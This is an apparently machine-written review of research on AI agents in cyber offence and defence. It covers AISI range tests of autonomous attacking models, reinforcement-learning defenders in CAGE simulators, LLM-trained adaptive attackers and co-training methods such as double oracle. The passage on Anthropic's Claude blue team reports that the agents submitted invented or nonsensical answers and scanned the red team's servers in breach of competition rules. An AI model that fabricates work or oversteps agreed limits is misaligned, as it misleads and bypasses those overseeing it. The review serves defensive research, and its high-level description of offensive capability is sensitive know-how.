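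In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines and used it to control them. Administrator access gives a defender a big advantage, but an attacker can use the tools that provide it equally well.

Some of the defender's success on the military network may have come from the short session. Each contest lasted about six hours, including the defender's head start. In the earlier tests, an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours to take the whole military network, compared with four hours for the company network. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of usable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That makes the time limit less likely to be the main cause, but all 20 contests had an active defender, so there is no undefended run of the same length for comparison.

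### A hardened network with nobody answering the alarms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how far AI models can get through a network without human help. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder cyber range, which has stronger security controls and no route to a break-in planted by its designers. Both OpenAI models named in the title still broke in on every run they completed.

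Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model fees, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429.

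Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team and no incident response by people or AI. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The machines lacked recent patches, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked poorly in virtual machines. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. The models' only goal was to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network.

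Some of these conditions made the attack easier, and others may have made it harder. Larger networks often have more ways in, such as forgotten machines and careless users. The models also worked alone, and AISI notes that human guidance, a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results.

The test shows that these models can find a way through a carefully built network that has only automatic protection. It can't show whether attack beats defence, because it had no defending agent. Alerts didn't hinder the attacker unless the endpoint software automatically blocked the action. In a report earlier in 2026, AISI had listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts among the features its ranges lacked. Zero Energy had some of the tooling but still no active defenders.

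A simple hypothetical case shows how much that could matter. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing the intruder and removing it for good. The probability that the attacker lasts for a run of t hours is

0.9ᵗ

which is about 0.57 for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 0.20 for its median run and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra's median run. Under this assumption the difference between the two models, which both scored 100%, becomes very large. The real chance of detection is unknown. It would also change during an attack, since a model that expected a response might work more quietly and take longer.

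RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing attacking agents against active defenders as well as passive, vulnerable systems.

### Claude's blue team in a student competition

An AI blue team has already faced human attackers in public. At the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition on 27 and 28 March 2026, Anthropic entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, run by two of its research fellows. The agents defended the same kind of network as eight student teams. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), a detailed account by a pseudonymous member of the red team, reports that the AI team finished fifth out of nine.

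It kept its services up less of the time than most student teams did, and lost more points to the red team's attacks. It was far more productive at the business tasks that organisers hand out during the event. Qweary believes it submitted more responses than all the other teams combined, but the judges considered over half of them nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The number of submissions probably helped its ranking.

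The AI team also damaged its own network. After it printed a letter boasting that it never slept, the red team replied with a hint that attackers had tampered with some of its services and files. Another attacker then took down its router. Once the connection returned, the agents started restoring their services, but soon shut them down again to remove what they took to be hidden back doors. They eventually corrected this, but lost a lot of time. Qweary blames the red team's message for the shutdowns. The order of events makes that plausible, but it is hard to prove.

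The agents found a back-door account, but Qweary had planted it to draw attention away from better hidden ones. They also scanned the red team's servers, which broke the competition's rules, and the organisers had to intervene.

Several conditions limit what this contest shows about how AI compares with people. Some of the attackers used Swarnam, a team of attacking agents that Qweary had built on Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Qweary, the student teams each had $100 in Claude credits, while the AI team's use was unlimited. The AI team had no access to some physical equipment, so it skipped the camera, the thermal printer and an industrial control panel. The red team could also decide how hard to attack each team, so two teams with the same score may have faced different attacks.

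Qweary attacked the AI team and built one of the tools used against it, so the account isn't neutral. Still, the competition required defenders to keep many services running and answer requests from a business while experienced people tried to mislead them, which tests on ranges mostly leave out. On this evidence, the AI team performed about as well as an average entrant but was seriously vulnerable to deception. One event in March 2026 can't establish how a newer model would do.

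### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Researchers should give both agents the same information about the network if they want to find out whether a model is better at attack or defence. To find out who would win on a real network, they should let the defender keep its map and passwords, since a real defender would have them. All of Alias Robotics' tests took this second approach, so their results reflect the defender's advantages as well as the model's skill at defence. The router mistake in Zero Energy shows that, with either approach, researchers need to check the attacker's starting position as carefully as the defender's.

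The time each side is given can decide who wins. The fifteen-minute limit in the Hack The Box matches stopped many attacks before they were complete, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. A long head start lets the defender close holes that the attacker would otherwise have used. Besides recording who was ahead at the deadline, researchers could measure how long the attacker takes to reach each stage and how long the defender takes to detect and remove the attacker. *Cybersecurity AI* recommends this kind of analysis for future work and suggests adding the delays that real organisations face when they install patches.

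Comparing the cost of an hour of defence with the cost of a single attack can mislead, because a defender has to work all year. In the 30-machine test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the central defender cost $1.31 for an hour, while a median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that hourly rate, a year of defence would cost about $11,500, or the price of 68 such attacks. The two figures come from different models and networks, so their ratio means little. A fair test would set a budget for each side over the same period and let the attacker spend its budget on repeated attempts.

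Researchers should also score both sides on the same events. If an attacker gets credit for any foothold, the defender should get credit for preventing one. Researchers should count outages separately, as when the 46 machines were divided into 13, 15 and 18, and record which side caused each one, because shutting down a hospital's servers harms patients whether the attacker or the defender does it.

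None of these tests trained the two agents against each other, and simulated defenders have failed against attackers trained to beat them. A comparison should therefore use the same model on both sides, put equal effort into each side's training and harness, and then repeat the contest with other models. It should also cover many networks. In the 20 contests by Balassone and colleagues, every result on one network favored one side and every result on the second favored the other, so we would learn much less from another ten runs on either network than from a few runs on a third.

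## Training a defender against scripted attackers in a simulated network

The oldest way to train a defender with a red agent is reinforcement learning on a simulated network, where the defender plays thousands of short games against a scripted attacker.

Many of these studies use the CAGE challenges, public contests run by TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first contest came out in August 2021, the next two in April and September 2022, and the fourth in February 2024. All four run on the CybORG simulator. Some papers credit the series to DARPA, but DARPA's own programme is CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments). *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024), which CASTLE funded, presents a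 mathematical model of the second challenge. By 2024, researchers had tried more than 30 methods on that challenge.

### Thirteen hosts and 145 possible actions

CAGE Challenge 2 simulates a small factory network with three subnets, as described in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). The first subnet has five user machines, and the second has three enterprise servers and a host for the defender. The third has three ordinary operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

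The attacker starts each game with root access (full control) on one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To take another host, the attacker has to find it, scan its services, exploit a flaw to get in and then escalate to root access. On the operational server, it can then disrupt the factory's work, an action called Impact.

The defender sees 52 bits, four for each host. The developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++* lists the five possible patterns for each group of four: no activity, a scan, an exploit in the last turn, an exploit in an earlier turn, or a Remove action by the defender. Scans always show up, and most exploits have a 95% chance of showing up. The bits don't show whether a Remove worked.

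The defender chooses one action per step:

- **Analyse** checks one host and reveals for certain whether the attacker has exploited it.
- **Remove** evicts an attacker that has ordinary access to a host, but fails against root access.
- **Restore** returns a host to a clean state even if the attacker has root access, and interrupts its service.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. There are eight kinds.
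- **Monitor** and **Sleep** have no target. Monitor looks over the whole network and Sleep does nothing.

Eleven of these actions need a target, and with 13 possible targets plus the two untargeted actions, that makes 145 choices.

The contest has three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route, from a user machine through two enterprise servers to the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next subnet. The third attacker does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

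### What five moves cost

Kiely and colleagues give the defender's score for each step as

r = −0.1(h − 1) − s − R − 10I

where h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access, and s is the number of servers. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because of the user machine that the attacker always holds. A perfect score is zero.

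Suppose the attacker has already gained root access on a second user machine. A short game might continue like this:

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Score |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Scans an enterprise server | Monitors the network | −0.1 |
| 2 | Gets into the server with ordinary access | Analyses the user machine | −0.1 |
| 3 | Escalates to root access on the server | Tries to remove the attacker from the server | −1.1 |
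| 4 | Scans a second server | Restores the first server | −1.1 |
| 5 | Scans the first server again | Restores the user machine | −1.0 |

The total is −3.4. The Remove in step 3 fails because both sides move at once and, according to the developer guide, an escalation beats a Remove on the same host. A Restore would have beaten the escalation.

A defender that did nothing in these five steps would have scored −3.5, so the repairs have barely improved the score so far. The benefit comes later, because if the attacker goes on to take the second enterprise server and the operational server and then disrupts the factory, the defender loses 13.1 points per step (0.1 for the user machine, 3 for the servers and 10 for the disruption). According to the guide, the 10-point penalty recurs until the defender restores the operational server.

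If only the penalty for a compromised user machine itself is counted, restoring the machine is worthwhile only if it would otherwise stay compromised for at least ten steps. The machine matters mainly because the attacker can use it as a base for attacking the servers, and the agent has to learn this from experience.

### The attacker is part of the environment

Researchers call this kind of task a partially observable Markov decision process. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* defines it with six components, ⟨S, A, T, O, r, b₀⟩:

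- S is the set of possible states of the network.
- A is the set of the defender's actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a.
- O(o | s, a) is the probability that the defender then receives observation o.
- r(s, a) is the reward.
- b₀ is the defender's initial belief, a probability for each possible starting state.

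The process is partially observable because the defender sees the observation o but never the state s. Suppose the defender believes there is a 10% chance that the attacker has just exploited a certain host, and no alert appears. If alerts catch 95% of exploits and never appear without one, the probability falls to 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. Since it isn't zero, a good policy may need to take earlier observations into account. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

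The attacker isn't one of the six components. Kiely and colleagues start from a more general version with several agents, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions. If the attacker follows fixed rules, its choices can be folded into T:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_red(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the attacker's actions b

Here π_red(b | s) is the probability that the script chooses action b, and P gives the combined result of both sides' actions. The state must include what the attacker has discovered so far, because the script's choices depend on it.

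B-line is therefore a fixed part of the defender's environment, like the firewall between two subnets. This makes training much simpler, but a new attacker creates a new decision problem, even on the same 13 hosts. Hammar and colleagues prove that an optimal defence exists in their model and that their search method converges on it given enough time. This defence is optimal only against the attacker in the model. In practice, less than 15 seconds of searching matched strategies that had taken hours to train.

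### How PPO improves the defender

Most of the CAGE 2 entries used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes an observation and assigns a probability to each action, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come.

In each round of training, the actor plays a batch of games, and PPO compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the action's advantage, A. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it corrects the critic. The updated actor plays the next batch.

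One lucky batch could push the actor too far, so PPO limits how much it gains from each change. It maximises the average of

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where w is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if the actor restored a certain server 10% of the time and this turned out well, raising the probability to 12% improves the objective but raising it further earns nothing extra. The next batch may support another increase.

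*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* describes a typical configuration. The network is a modified version of CAGE 2 with 16 hosts and 178 possible actions. The actor and the critic each have two hidden layers of 256 units. Training lasts 500,000 steps, divided into games of 200 steps. The learning rate is 0.003, and each update uses a batch of 1,024 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. The researchers trained five defenders from different random starting points, all on a single graphics card.

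### Five defenders, simulated users and a library of attacks

CAGE Challenge 4 is much closer to the work of a real security team. Five blue agents defend a military network, two in each of its deployed networks and one at headquarters. Some of them can exchange messages of just eight bits. Each security zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, with the numbers drawn at random for each game, so a defender can't memorise the layout.

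The Analyse action takes two steps, Remove takes three and Restore takes five, and nobody can work on a host during a Restore. Every host has a simulated user who sometimes sets off a false alarm or lets in an attacker by opening a phishing email.

The penalties depend largely on whether these users can work. In an operational zone, the defenders usually lose 1 point when a piece of local work fails, but they lose 10 if that zone's mission is active. The score therefore accounts for availability, and the defenders have to change their priorities during a game.

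The scores are still hard to interpret despite the extra realism. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got average scores of −191.34 and −131.34, close to the published ones. They found that the simulator also deducts a point for every Restore command, which the official penalty tables omit. This deduction accounts for about 41% of KEEP's lost points and, in a second comparison, for 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders. H-MARL Expert therefore leads mainly because it sends fewer Restore commands.

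The scores are also noisy. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that shape the network but not those the defender uses to choose its actions. The 95% confidence intervals for both averages were about 20 points wide, while the top two entries on the leaderboard were less than 5 points apart.

CyberWheel, another simulator, makes the attacks more recognisable. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), its attacker draws on Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests linked to ATT&CK techniques. The attacker usually starts with scans that are hard to notice, then moves between hosts, gains higher privileges and finally does damage. The attacks have realistic names and order, but they are still simulated. Researchers can easily change the network, actions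 and rewards by editing text files. The defender in this study could only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

### Choosing what to reward

A defender learns to protect whatever its reward covers. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* shows this with a reward that deliberately omits three important servers. The trained defender protected the operational server well, but the three omitted servers suffered about as much damage as they did under a defender that only watched.

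A bonus for protecting the three servers worked on the 16-host network, where the defender chose a protective action in about 91% of steps. On the largest networks, with up to 61 hosts, it had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare to learn from. They had more success leaving the trained policy unchanged and blending its action probabilities with those of a second policy that favours the three servers. An operator can adjust the blend without retraining, but the extra protection lowers the score on the original task.

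Simpler rewards can also change the kind of defence an agent learns. On a faster version of CAGE 2, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, replaced the penalties with a single point for every step in which the attacker had compromised no hosts and was in the user subnet. In games of 100 steps against B-line, this gave mixed results:

| Average per game, except where stated | Single-point reward | Standard CAGE 2 penalties |
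|---|---:|---:|
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, in the worst 5% of games | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Root access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restores | 66 | 86 |

The defender trained with the single-point reward kept the attacker away from the enterprise servers but allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, the outcome that the standard score penalizes most heavily.

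The agents trained on the standard penalties were also a weak baseline. Their restores alone would have lost them about 86 points per game, whereas the best contest entry lost less than 12 points in total against the same attacker over the same number of steps. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how a simple reward would do against the standard one with a well-tuned agent.

A simple reward can also fail completely. When Bates and colleagues used a reward that did nothing but deduct a point each time the attacker disrupted the operational server, the agents allowed about five disruptions per game. As a defender improves, it receives that penalty less often and can learn less from it.

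Mukherjee and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a description of CyberWheel and a reward table written by experts, then asked it to propose rewards for a more "proactive" defender. The experts' table subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy. The model's first proposal added 20 points instead, even if no attacker ever touched the decoy. After the researchers refined their request, the second proposal subtracted 5 points for placing a decoy and 5 for doing nothing.

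They also asked the model to rewrite the points for the attacker's actions to reflect a "stealthy" or "aggressive" attacker. This produced nine combinations, each tested in 50 games on a 15-host network. The table shows the number of steps that 95% of games exceeded before the attacker first did damage.

| Attacker's points during training | Experts' defender rewards | Model's first proposal | Model's second proposal |
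|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch between policies depending on the attacker it faces. Their experiment can't show this, because the attacker followed the same script in all nine combinations and only the points the defender received during training changed. With 50 games per combination, each figure also depends on the two or three worst games. The results show that a language model can write a usable reward table and that the choice of rewards makes a real difference, but not that the model's tables are reliably better than an expert's.

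### What the winning agents learned

The best CAGE 2 entries defended the same network in quite different ways. The highest-ranked agent in Kiely and colleagues' results mostly analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it gained root access. The next two relied on decoys, which take one step to place and usually use up at least two of the attacker's steps.

Cardiff University's winning team built some of its agent's skill in by hand. *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) describes the team's additions to PPO: a memory of past scans, a choice of decoys suited to each host, and a rule to use Remove when a host had no room for another decoy.

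Many entries were much better against one attacker than against the other. These are 95% confidence intervals for the average score in games of 100 steps:

| Entry | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent 1, several specialist policies plus fixed rules | −14.01 to −13.51 | −16.84 to −16.35 |
| Agent 2, groups of policies that vote | −11.78 to −11.01 | −19.71 to −19.05 |
| Agent 14, several specialist policies | −17.75 to −17.12 | −59.25 to −56.19 |
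| Agent 16, a single policy | −56.88 to −51.14 | −30.62 to −26.75 |

Agents with several specialist policies generally did best. A selector identifies which script is attacking and hands control to the policy trained against it. Kiely and colleagues note that a single policy trained against one attacker does badly against others, while one trained against all of them is less effective than each specialist. Using specialists depends on knowing the attackers, which is sensible in a contest with known opponents, but the agent has no specialist for an attacker outside its training set.

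The policies also exploited patterns in the attackers' behaviour. B-line sticks to its plan even when the plan fails, and Agent 2 learned to rely heavily on one type of decoy against it. Against Meander, which attacks more widely, the same agent spread different decoys across the network and restored more machines. Relying on one type of decoy would be much less useful against an attacker that recognised a decoy and moved on.

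Faults in the simulator probably shaped the policies too. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that some exploits didn't reliably trigger the penalty and that others were unusually hard to see in the defender's observations. According to the developer guide, the original simulator also reported every Remove as a success, even when it had failed. An agent could therefore waste moves on failed Removes, and its total score wouldn't show which ones. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, tracked important events within games to explain where two of the contest's agents succeeded and failed.

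Agents can't memorise the network layout in CAGE 4 because it is random, but the standard attacker still picks each action with fixed probabilities. Rice and colleagues wrote a variant called Wrecker, which has the same actions but gains root access faster, returns more often to hosts it already controls and spends more time doing damage. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843.

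Wrecker would hurt almost any defender more than the standard attacker does, so a sixfold loss doesn't prove that the two agents had overfitted to the standard one. In an intermediate test, Rice and colleagues changed only the action probabilities and left the choice of host random, and KEEP scored −317. Most of the damage therefore came from Wrecker's preference for hosts it already controlled.

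Both agents already had the actions needed to limit some of that damage. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that restored compromised hosts whenever the responsible agent was free, and it recovered 59% of the extra loss for KEEP and 67% for H-MARL Expert. A real defender would recover less, because the rule had access to the simulator's true state.

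## Training against attackers that adapt

Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker by hand, but they took its format from *Trident*, an August 2026 study in which the attacker learned its own strategy. The researchers rewarded a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, for beating live defenders in simulation. Four CAGE 4 defenders lost on average 628% more points to the trained attacker than to the standard scripted one, and the CyberWheel defender lost over 99% of its reward. Failures like these are the main argument for co-training, in which red and blue agents both learn by training against each other.

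The model doesn't choose its attack step by step. It reads a summary of an earlier game and outlines a strategy, and a second model turns the outline into a short program that steers the attackers for a whole game. Another program then scores the game's log, adding points for progress and deducting them for failed actions. The model writes eight strategies at a time, and training compares each one's score r with the rest of the group:

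A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Strategies with a positive A become more likely. The attacker therefore adapts between games but follows a fixed program during each one. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each defender. For comparison, they trained a plain reinforcement learning attacker without a language model.

| Defender's average score | Standard script | Plain learning attacker | Language-model attacker | Points lost to the language model, relative to the script |
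|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| Another H-MARL variant | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel's PPO defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

### What a 628% loss means

The best possible score in CAGE 4 is zero and there is no lower limit, so a defender's losses can grow by far more than 100%. Each percentage is the extra loss divided by the original loss. For KEEP, that is (2,084 − 202)/202, or about 930%. An average increase of 628% means the defenders' losses averaged 7.3 times their original size, not that the attacker broke into seven times as many machines.

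The average also depends on how well each defender did to begin with. H-MARL Expert lost an extra 717 points, a 541% increase. The other H-MARL variant lost an extra 1,301 points, but this is only a 138% increase because it was already losing 941. If we add up the four defenders' losses before calculating the percentage, the increase is 376%.

The CyberWheel figure is easier to interpret because its defender normally earns positive points, mainly by luring the attacker to decoys. The trained attacker learned to give up on a host after repeated failures, which took away most of the defender's points.

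An attacker that learns can still be weak. The plain learning attacker trained for 4 million steps against each defender but raised the CAGE 4 losses by only 36% on average. One of the H-MARL variants lost far fewer points to it than to the standard script. A team that tested its defenders only against this attacker might have concluded that they were fairly robust.

An attacker can also be strong without learning. H-MARL Expert lost 843 points to Wrecker and 850 to the language model's attacker, although the two results come from separate evaluations. When Rice and colleagues raised the weight Wrecker gave to hosts it already controlled, from 4% to 64%, KEEP's average score fell steadily from −325 to −1,116. So the 628% figure, which comes from four defenders facing one particular attacker, would have been different with another attacker. Both studies show that defenders with good scores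 against the standard script can do very badly when the attacker's priorities change.

*Trident* kept every defender frozen and left co-training as future work, so it demonstrates the problem but doesn't test whether retraining defenders against the attacker would fix it. There is some reason to think retraining would help, because the simple restore rule that Rice and colleagues added recovered more than half of the extra loss to Wrecker.

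### Taking turns and learning together

The simplest way to co-train two agents is to let them take turns:

1. Freeze the attacker and train the defender until its score stops improving.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it.
3. Go back to step 1 with the new attacker.

A frozen opponent is part of the environment, just as a scripted one is, so ordinary PPO works in each step. The result is approximately a best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against that opponent. But each agent spends a long time perfecting its play against an opponent that is about to change.

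In simultaneous training, both agents play the same batch of games, then update before the next batch. Each agent always faces the other's current version, so neither wastes training on an outdated opponent. But an action that worked in one batch may fail in the next because the opponent has changed.

Both methods depend on the attacker and defender having opposed rewards. In CyberWheel's standard scoring, the attacker earns points for damaging a decoy, and the defender earns points for luring it there. When *Trident* left out a penalty for touching decoys, the attacker kept returning to them and both sides' scores rose. Only the attacker was learning in that case, but if both sides had been, the same fault could have taught them to cooperate.

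### How both sides can go in circles

Suppose a defender can watch only one of two servers. An attack on the unwatched server costs the defender 10 points if it's server A and 5 if it's server B, while an attack on the watched server costs nothing. If the two agents take turns, training may go like this:

- The attacker has been attacking A, so the defender learns to watch A.
- The attacker learns to attack B.
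- The defender learns to watch B.
- The attacker goes back to A.

After each of its training turns, the defender has a perfect score against the latest attacker, but it never improves overall. Researchers call this cycling. Each side forgets how to beat earlier opponents because training against the latest one overwrites what it had learned. Agents that train simultaneously can also cycle, with each always adapting to the other's most recent change.

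The defender does better to choose at random. If it watches A with probability p, it loses 10(1 − p) on average when the attacker chooses A and 5p when the attacker chooses B. These are equal when

10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3

and the defender then loses 3.33 points on average whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best mixture is to attack A one-third of the time. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

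Against an attacker that always chooses A, a defender using the mixture loses 3.33, while one that always watches A loses nothing. But the mixture's worst-case loss is also 3.33, compared with 5 for always watching A and 10 for always watching B. A robust defender may therefore have a lower training score than a brittle one.

### Evolving both teams in CAGE 4

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended CAGE 4 so that the red team could learn as well as the blue team. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate controllers and make altered copies of the better ones. Some controllers were tables of the probability of each action in each situation, and others were short programs of if-statements. In one variant, a language model suggested the alterations to the programs, and 92% of the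 4,552 suggestions from GPT-3.5 were valid code.

The researchers ran each kind of controller in two ways. In one-sided evolution, one team evolved while the other followed a fixed script. In coevolution, both teams evolved, and every red candidate played every blue candidate. Each team had ten candidates, so a generation of coevolution required 100 pairings instead of 10. A candidate's fitness was its average result against all its opponents. Games lasted 75 steps instead of the usual 500, and the researchers ran six trials of at least 20 generations.

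When the two teams evolved together, both teams' scores fluctuated. Their best scores were lower, and their worst scores less bad, than when a team evolved against a fixed opponent. Teams with a fixed opponent also stayed at their peaks for longer.

Coevolved agents were scored in games against opponents that were also improving, so their lower scores don't show that they were worse. The one-sided task was also too easy for the blue team. Even the random starting populations always contained a defender with a perfect score of zero, so training against the fixed attacker could not improve the best candidates' scores. The short games and small number of repetitions probably made perfect scores easier to get. When both sides evolved, defenders with one type of probability table rarely reached zero, so their opponents at least remained challenging.

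The fluctuations may be a sign of cycling, but confirming this would require testing later agents against earlier opponents. Hemberg and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test the evolved teams against opponents from outside the training run. Their study shows how scores behave during co-training, but not whether the resulting defender is more robust.

### Keeping a population of past opponents

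One way to prevent forgetting is to store old versions of the attacker and keep using them as training opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that played the computer game StarCraft. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaStar learned in a league. Its main agents trained against their own past versions, which prevented forgetting, and against "exploiters" that looked for their weaknesses.

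A league needs a rule for how often each opponent should appear. If all of them appear equally often, the defender spends as much time on feeble early attackers as on dangerous recent ones. The double oracle algorithm, which dates from 2003, works out the proportions by solving a game:

1. Play every stored defender against every stored attacker and record the average results in a table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of that table, which gives a mixture of defenders and a mixture of attackers.
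3. Train a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of defenders.
4. Store any new policy that does better than its side's current mixture, then repeat. If neither does better, stop.

For the two servers, starting with one policy on each side, the algorithm needs three rounds:

| Round | Stored defenders | Stored attackers | Defender's average loss at equilibrium | What training adds |
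|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Watch A | Attack A | 0 | Attack B |
| 2 | Watch A | Attack A, attack B | 5 | Watch B |
| 3 | Watch A, watch B | Attack A, attack B | 3.33 | Nothing |

If the two sides had taken turns training, the defender would have discarded "watch A" as soon as the attacker moved to B. Double oracle keeps that policy and calculates that the defender should use it two-thirds of the time. The finished defence is a set of policies, each with a probability, and the defender picks one at random according to those probabilities before each game.

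The algorithm is certain to reach an equilibrium of the full game if both sides can always find an exact best response and the number of possible policies is finite. The first condition fails on a simulated network. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that finding an exact best response is intractable in a large cyber-defence game, so its attackers and defenders learn approximate ones by reinforcement learning.

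When responses are approximate, the algorithm may stop because the defence is good or because the latest attacker trained badly. For example, if the only attacker in step 3 had been like the plain learning attacker in *Trident*, the algorithm could have stopped with a defender that a better attacker would have beaten easily.

Researchers were already using learned responses in 2019. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* applied double oracle to deciding which security alerts to investigate first. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* applied it to defenders that keep changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

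In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle to train and compare defenders for simulated networks. Their main concern was the amount of training, since every round requires new runs for both sides. The table of results also grows. With 11 policies per side, it has 121 pairings, which require 12,100 games if each pairing is played 100 times.

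To speed up training, they used potential-based reward shaping, which gives an agent early hints without changing which policy is best. In its usual form, it replaces the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a score for how promising a state looks. For a defender, Φ might be minus the number of compromised hosts, so cleaning a host pays off immediately. When we add up the discounted rewards over a game, the Φ terms for all the intermediate states cancel out. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that.

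Palmer and colleagues also use several learning algorithms to produce the responses in each round. This should make the stopping rule more reliable, because one algorithm may find a weakness that another misses.

The number of possible actions also makes training difficult. *CyGym* (2025) models a defender that can act on any subset of the devices in a network, and 30 devices have more than a billion subsets. Its method improves an action piece by piece, keeping the versions with the highest learned value estimates, so it never has to list every possible action.

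Even an exact equilibrium covers only the actions and rewards in the simulator. It limits how much the defender can lose to any attacker the simulator can represent, but not to an attacker using a technique the simulator omits.

### Attackers kept out of training

A defender trained against a population of attackers should do better against attackers it has not seen, but researchers rarely test this directly. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested it in an abstract game where an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Each can spend points to take it over, spend fewer to check who has it, or do nothing. Neither learns of the other's moves without checking or attempting a takeover. Holding the resource earns points at every step. An agent that constantly retakes it will usually keep control but may lose points overall, much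 like a defender that keeps restoring healthy machines.

The researchers compared two defenders. One took turns with its opponent, each training against the other's latest version. The other used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general form of double oracle in which the responses come from reinforcement learning. These were their average rewards:

| Defender | Opponents in the training pool | Opponents kept out of training |
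|---|---:|---:|
| Taking turns | 23 | 14 |
| PSRO | 31 | 32 |

The defender trained against a population did better in both tests, and its lead was larger against unfamiliar opponents. We would expect this if taking turns leads to forgetting. The best hand-written defender averaged 13.8 against the training pool.

The test was fairly easy, though. The unfamiliar opponents were rule-based agents, and although some adjust to the defender's behaviour, none had trained to beat this defender. The game also has no hosts, alerts or users. A stricter test would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, as *Trident* did with defenders that had learned from scripts.

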